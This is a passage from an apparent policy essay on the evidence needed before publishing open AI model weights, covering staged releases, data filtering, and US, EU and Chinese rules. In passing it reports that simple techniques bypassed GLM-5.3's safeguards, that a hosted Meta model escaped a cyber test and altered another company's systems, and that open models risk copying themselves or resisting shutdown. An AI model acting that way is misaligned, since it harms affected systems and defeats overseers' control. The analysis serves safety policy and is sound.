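Outside testers are valuable partly because they try things the developer hasn't thought of. A month before the Apertus release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested whether the weights worked properly. They found faults that the team's own tests had missed, including one that made the larger model invent the result of a tool it had called. The team fixed that fault before publication. If the problem had been a dangerous capability, the team could still have cancelled the public release, though 15 organisations already had the weights.

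### Safeguards meant to last after release

A developer can also try to make a model that stays safe when other people train it, but most attempts do poorly. Inventors of new defences often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack these models, even the best last only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

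Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. According to Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. It also removed many harmless documents.

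These models were far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Larger models may learn more from the hazardous text that filtering misses, and it is unclear whether they would need stricter filtering. The results also come from the people who built the safeguard, so a serious attempt by outsiders to break it would be very informative.

The safeguard failed when the researchers gave a filtered model a suitable textbook or scientific paper containing the missing information, which let it answer questions about biological threats well. The filtering might still hinder a novice who relies on the model to search for that material, because models may be worse at finding answers in fields they know little about, as people are. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

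OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. This result doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, since a halved dataset still leaves a lot to learn from, but it does mean that developers should measure what a filter achieved before relying on it.

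Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on specific findings that a model learns from particular documents, such as the conditions under which an experiment works. A capable model might still work out some of these findings by reasoning. Filtering is less suited to cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. GLM-5.3 became much better at cyberattacks without a new base model, so filtering the original training data again would not have prevented the improvement.

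### What staged releases have taught

A staged release can produce evidence that tests before release cannot, if someone looks for it and the developer can still stop the release. Three well-known releases allowed very different amounts of time between announcing the model and publishing its weights.

| Model | What came before the weights | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (2019) | Open weights of smaller versions | 264 days |
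| Kimi K3 (2026) | Public hosted access | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Access for vetted security partners | 14 days |

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages, which Commey calls the standard example of using time as a policy tool. It published smaller versions first, and when it released the largest in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI could have stopped before the final release, but it couldn't take back the versions it had already published or see how people were using their copies. How people used a small model was also limited evidence about a larger one.

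Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) shows a countdown to the second date, with 230 people waiting, and lists no condition for the release. The clearest public lesson from the hosted stage was about demand. Three days after hosted access opened, Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, but it kept to its plan for the weights, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

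The British and American government institutes also tested Kimi K3's cyber skills that month. A bad enough result could in principle have led Moonshot AI to delay the release, though abandoning a public countdown would have been embarrassing. Once the weights were uploaded, the company had almost no time to reconsider. By 27 July, the online marketplace OpenRouter was already offering the model from seven providers (Willison, 2026).

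When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. During that time, it would test and strengthen the safeguards, and only selected security partners would get the sensitive features. A researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

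Z.AI had trained the model to find flaws but was surprised by how quickly it improved. It is encouraging that the company noticed this unexpected level of capability while it still had the only copy of the weights.

Z.AI also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Defenders could use it, but they had only two weeks before the weights came out on 28 August. Verizon estimated that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the critical flaws under attack, so many systems were probably still unpatched when the weights were released.

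The two weeks were also too short for some of the most useful outside evidence. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September, nearly three weeks after Z.AI released the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) followed on 29 September. In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI.

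Z.AI could cancel the release at any time before uploading the weights, but it set the length of the delay before it knew the test results. A fixed delay works well for repairing known problems, but less well for deciding whether to publish at all.

Thinking Machines proposes a more informative sequence for future models. Defenders would get hosted access first, and vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers. Vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before any decision on open weights. The company does not promise to publish the weights at the end, and it has not yet said what evidence would justify each step or what would halt the sequence.

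Hosted fine-tuning seems the most useful of these stages for finding a missed capability, because the developer can see what people try to train the model to do while the weights are still private. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this stage to prepare for an open release will usually not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to observe realistic misuse. This exposes the public to some of the danger, but the developer can limit access to vetted users.

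Developers might one day have other intermediate steps, such as publishing part of a model and keeping the rest on their servers, so that nobody could run it without them. Splitting a model this way makes it slower, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Researchers do not yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to keep back to prevent this.

### Which results would justify publishing the weights

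The most convincing result would be that a worst-case version of the model still fails, by a wide margin, at steps an attacker cannot skip. The testers should also have shown that their methods detect the dangerous capability in a model known to have it, and outside specialists should have reached the same result independently.

The margin between a model's capabilities and a dangerous level has to be wide because people will keep improving the model after release. GLM-5.3's 30-point gain on ExploitBench suggests how much can change in two months. If a model is only a few points below a dangerous level, ordinary improvements may soon take it past.

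Testers can also be more confident that they have reached a model's limit if scores stop rising as they put in more effort. When OpenAI had many copies of gpt-oss answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, the scores did not improve. On the hacking challenges, the model kept solving more problems when given more attempts, though slowly. The biology result is therefore better evidence that testers had reached the model's limit, at least for that method.

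A developer could also justify publishing a model that has a dangerous ability if an existing open model has the same ability after the same worst-case training, or if defenders have already installed protections against it. A period of hosted fine-tuning that turned up nothing alarming would strengthen the case, provided the developer searched the records and decided beforehand what would count as alarming.

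No current test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In February 2026, Zhang notes, Anthropic acknowledged that even extensive testing could not confidently rule out that its Opus 4.6 model could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected that clearly ruling out the next capability level might soon be difficult or impossible with its current methods.

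Tests cannot measure what people will add to a model after its weights are published. Researchers also cannot safely carry out a complete biological attack to see whether the model's help would be enough.

These limits matter most for the leading models, where the margin is smallest, and less for a model like Apertus, whose testers found it well behind other open models at hacking. OpenAI's researchers thought even small open models could reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. They expected developers would then need new ways to keep releases safe, such as models that users cannot train for certain tasks.

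## How laws and company policies treat the mode of deployment

Developers mostly decide for themselves how thoroughly to test a model before publishing its weights. If an irreversible release calls for stronger evidence, laws and company policies should set their strictest requirements for open weights, but few do. The main American review programme covers only closed models, and EU law places lighter duties on most open models than on hosted ones.

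### The American review programme

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It creates a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities. Government agencies develop classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

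The order does not mention open weights, and it rules out using the review to create a licensing requirement for publishing models. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, participating developers still decide when to release their models, and the government cannot veto a release.

Thirty days of government testing would be more valuable for an open model than for a hosted one, because the provider of a hosted model could still act if testers found a dangerous capability on day 40. However, the tests in the order concern cyber abilities, so they would be unlikely to find a missed biological capability.

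The White House finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop*, citing people briefed on it, reports that it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models once they are released. During a review, the company keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its employees' access and logs who uses it.

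The review may not be entirely voluntary for hosted models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after the administration agreed. A hosted model may therefore need something close to official permission, while the framework lets a developer publish an equally capable open model without any review. The irreversibility argument implies that the open model should face the stricter review.

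### Why the framework left out open models

Officials have not published their reasons for excluding open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, and that the administration wanted to reduce security risks without losing the technology race to China. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. *The White House sets open weights free* (Tech Brew) suggests that the administration may want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

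The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer points out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that a voluntary programme would also do little about Chinese developers, who have no reason to seek the US government's approval.

The gap in capability is the best of these reasons. If closed models are several months ahead, they will usually be the first to acquire a new dangerous capability, so reviewers should concentrate on them. But the framework already covers only state-of-the-art models, so it would exclude weaker open models even without the exemption. The exemption matters only when an open model has reached the state of the art, which is when missing a dangerous capability would do the most harm.

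MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which got out of a cyber test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense for that plan to exempt the new model from the same testing.

The results of worst-case testing on an open model still apply after users remove its safeguards. This answers the common objection that removable safeguards make reviewing an open model pointless. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation.

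Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems more afraid of a few closed AI companies dominating the market than of Chinese competition. The fear is reasonable, but a quick review, free for developers, of the few most capable open models would do little to help those companies.

### The plan to include them

The exclusion of open models may not last. On 4 August, officials told AI companies that they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, *WIRED* reported that the administration was preparing to add them, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

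According to a Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a White House official expected open models to come under the framework within months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some officials worried that businesses would avoid open models that lacked the official approval closed ones could get, and that up to 30 days of testing would slow development.

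It is hard to tell whether the change has happened. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still secret. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns. Officials could add open models to an unpublished framework without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement by December is weak evidence either way.

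Developers can't prepare for a test if its criteria are secret, and this is a particular problem for open developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left them out of the August preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

The reported trigger resembles advice that the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, gave in July 2024. It recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models and how far they trail closed ones, compare the evidence with set thresholds, and act if the risks became large enough. It also warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. Such monitoring works only if someone measures each model before its release, because if officials have to download an open model to learn that it has crossed a threshold, everyone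 else can download it too.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, treats hosting a model and publishing its weights alike. It counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model in either way. The Act does not set a level of risk that would block a release.

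### Open models under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts some open models from some of its duties. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. Providers outside the EU also have to appoint a representative there. Articles 53 and 54 remove these duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. A model under a restrictive licence does not qualify, even if anyone can download it. All providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

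The relief rests on the idea that publishing a model already makes much of this information available. This is true of the model's architecture but less true of its evaluation results, which the documentation would include and which nobody can recover from the weights.

The relief does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the provider can contest this. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active weight for each token of text. Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion weights at a time, would therefore exceed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, and developers have trained leading models on more than that. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks identified, report serious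 incidents and protect the model's security. Tse and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice applies these duties to open models as well.

The Act's recitals, which explain its reasoning but impose no duties, come close to the irreversibility argument. They list a model's release method and the possibility of removing its safeguards among the factors that influence systemic risk. According to the recitals, early notice to regulators is especially important for planned open releases, because complying with the Act may be harder after release. The formal duties are the same whether or not the weights are published, but a provider that assesses its model's risks properly should need more evidence before publishing them.

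These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, but not the basic duties on general-purpose models, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

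Responsibility for an open model can also pass to someone else after its release. According to Tse and colleagues, a company that modifies an open model becomes its provider under the EU rules if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators could enforce this rule against a business that retrains a model for sale, but hardly against an anonymous person who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result.

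### What an EU recall could achieve

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, the products built on models. The term covers any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. If the same definition applied to a model, a developer could comply by making a serious attempt, even if the attempt recovered no copies.

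For published weights, the result would be much like the takedowns of LLaMA and WizardLM-2, except that companies would cooperate more. Businesses in the EU would probably stop offering the model, since regulators can find and fine them, but attackers would keep their copies.

The Commission's power to restrict a model's availability could be more effective if used before publication. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the computing threshold, which the provider can usually predict before training ends. But providers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and the Commission would need evidence of danger before publication. A hosted stage as short as Kimi K3's might not provide that evidence in time. The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels argues in *Beyond the Binary* that existing rules are not equipped for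 models that developers cannot recall.

### China's rules for public services

China's main binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. It must also stop illegal output and act against users who break the law. Research and development is exempt if it isn't offered as a service to the public in China, so a company that only publishes weights has far fewer duties than one that runs a chatbot.

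This is because the rules mainly control what people in China read and write, and a model file on a website produces no text until someone runs it. A company that uses the file to offer a public chatbot in China takes on the duties of a service provider. The rules therefore require less of an open release, but not because anyone concluded that it was safer.

According to Tse and colleagues, China's national standards committee, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. These measures are better suited to preventing accidents than deliberate misuse, because an attacker would ignore a list of prohibited uses.

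### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The clearest attempt to set stricter requirements for open releases is also Chinese. In November 2026, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published a voluntary framework by Tse and colleagues. Under this framework, an open model counts as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

The framework has four factors: the environment in which people use the model, who might cause harm, what the model enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model exceeds the threshold when the first three together are more than society can absorb. Open release increases the risk from the first two because nobody supervises the model's use, and everyone from casual users to well-funded groups gets it at once.

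Tse and colleagues also say that developers should judge a hosted model's capability as they intend to run it, with its safeguards, and an open model's by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. The possibility of fine-tuning is a good reason to test for the worst case, but developers could then count the same risk twice. A developer that has already tested the model without its safeguards shouldn't also lower the threshold merely because people can remove them. It could still lower the threshold because the exposure lasts longer and users will keep improving the model.

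The developer then publishes the weights, restricts access or suspends the release, depending on whether the model falls in the framework's green, yellow or red zone. A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk is broadly acceptable even for altered versions. The developer can host a yellow-zone model while continuing to evaluate an open release.

A developer should repeat the relevant tests whenever it materially changes the model, its tools or its mode of release. Under this rule, a clean result for a hosted model would not be enough to justify publishing its weights later. A red rating also need not be permanent, because society may be able to cope with the risk if defences improve.

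The framework gives no numerical thresholds specific to open models, and developers apply it to their own models, so two companies could put the same model in different zones. It also leaves out the danger that people lose control of an AI system, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases that danger. This is a reasonable reading of limited evidence, but developers then need another way to judge models that might copy themselves or resist shutdown.

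### What the companies' policies imply

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each have a safety policy with capability thresholds. Most of these policies' implications for open weights are indirect. Tse and colleagues observed that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open models.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can release a model with High capability only if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI could hardly meet this condition for an open model with current methods, because users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI judged gpt-oss to be below High but still ran its worst-case study, which the written policy did not require.

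Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protection against theft as models become more capable. In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under a security standard meant to stop criminals from stealing its weights. Publishing the weights would defeat that purpose, so the standard effectively bans open release of the model.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a level of security for a model's weights at each critical level of capability. The policy allows open release below the critical levels but gives a strong reason against it above them. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models.

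Meta's policy matters more for open weights because the company has published so many leading models. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model it rated high-risk and would stop developing one it rated critical. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta's later Advanced AI Scaling Framework acknowledges that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped. This gives developers more reason to test such models before release.

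All four policies can block the release of a model that tests have found to be dangerous. They offer less protection when tests miss a capability, because the model is then classified as below the threshold. A policy could deal with this by requiring worst-case testing, and a stated detection rate, for every leading model whose weights the company plans to publish.

### Whether export controls can reach published weights

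Governments can also restrict a model's export. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some very large closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule's broad exclusion for published weights, which left most open AI development outside the controls. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

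The exemption had some logic, because requiring a licence for a closed model achieves little if foreigners can download a better open one. But it also meant that each stronger open release would free more closed models from control. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, But AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* reports that the Trump administration retired the rule and promised simpler guidance.

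In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to order Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was novel for the department to claim authority over a model and to treat access to that model as an export. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have stopped Anthropic's own service but not copies run by others.

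*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The most effective point is before the developer uploads the model's weights. A government could require a licence for publication, but US export rules generally exempt published information, and a developer could argue that weights are protected speech. A court might then ask for strong evidence of imminent danger, as in the case of *The Progressive*, and the government would find it hard to provide such evidence for a capability that tests have missed.

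Just Security raises other objections. Developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about domestic misuse. A licence that applied only to models with a proven dangerous capability would have much smaller drawbacks, but it would depend on the same tests.

After a model is published, the remaining points of control are the companies that store and run it. MacCarthy argues that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud providers, and that having to get a model illicitly would deter ordinary users. A ban would probably deter casual misuse, but a determined group could get a copy from abroad. MacCarthy accepts that the US would need cooperation from other countries, especially China.

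Axios reports that the Trump administration has considered making American companies liable for breaches caused by Chinese models they host, cutting off access to Chinese models through a trade blacklist called the Entity List, and issuing an official warning. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". These measures would target models by nationality rather than by test results, so they could block a harmless Chinese model and miss a dangerous American one.

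China may also restrict exports of AI models. *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips* (Hamamoto, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of 21 July that Chinese authorities were considering restrictions. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the best open and closed models since June but had not made a decision. The options ranged from light registration to keeping future models in China. A rule that kept weights in China would apply before publication, when control is still possible. It would protect other countries from a dangerous capability that testing missed only as a side effect, and only if the weights did not leak.

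### The rules compared

| Rule or policy | Force | Evidence required for open weights, compared with hosting | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, 2024 | Advice | No extra restriction at the time | Monitor first, and act if risks pass a threshold |
| US export rule, January 2025 | Binding, since retired | Less, as published weights were exempt | Controls cannot hold back what anyone can download |
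| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary | The same, as it makes no distinction | Early government access to models with strong cyber abilities |
| US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Binding, lifted after 18 days | Not applicable, as it covered two hosted models | National security |
| US review framework, August 2026 | Voluntary, with pressure on hosted providers | Less, as it excludes open models | Open models were weaker, and the US wants to compete |
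| Reported extension of that framework | Unconfirmed | The same, once open models reach the frontier | Equal capability calls for equal review |
| California's frontier AI act | Binding | The same | Disclosure for any deployment |
| EU AI Act, ordinary models | Binding | Less documentation | Publication already reveals much of the information |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding | The same duties, though the release mode affects the risk assessment | Openness does not excuse a serious risk |
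| China's rules on generative AI | Binding | Less, if the company only publishes weights | The rules target services to the public |
| TC260 guidance | Advice | Extra warnings and shared rules, but no set level of evidence | Responsibility spreads to users and communities |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI, November 2026 | Voluntary | More | Developers cannot monitor or reverse an open release |
| OpenAI | Company policy | More in practice | Safeguards must hold, and no remedy exists after release |
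| Anthropic | Company policy | No explicit standard, but security rules prevent publication above a threshold | Weights need protection from theft |
| Google DeepMind | Company policy | No explicit standard, but security levels discourage publication above a threshold | Weights need protection from theft |
| Meta | Company policy | The same risk thresholds | No release of a model rated high-risk |
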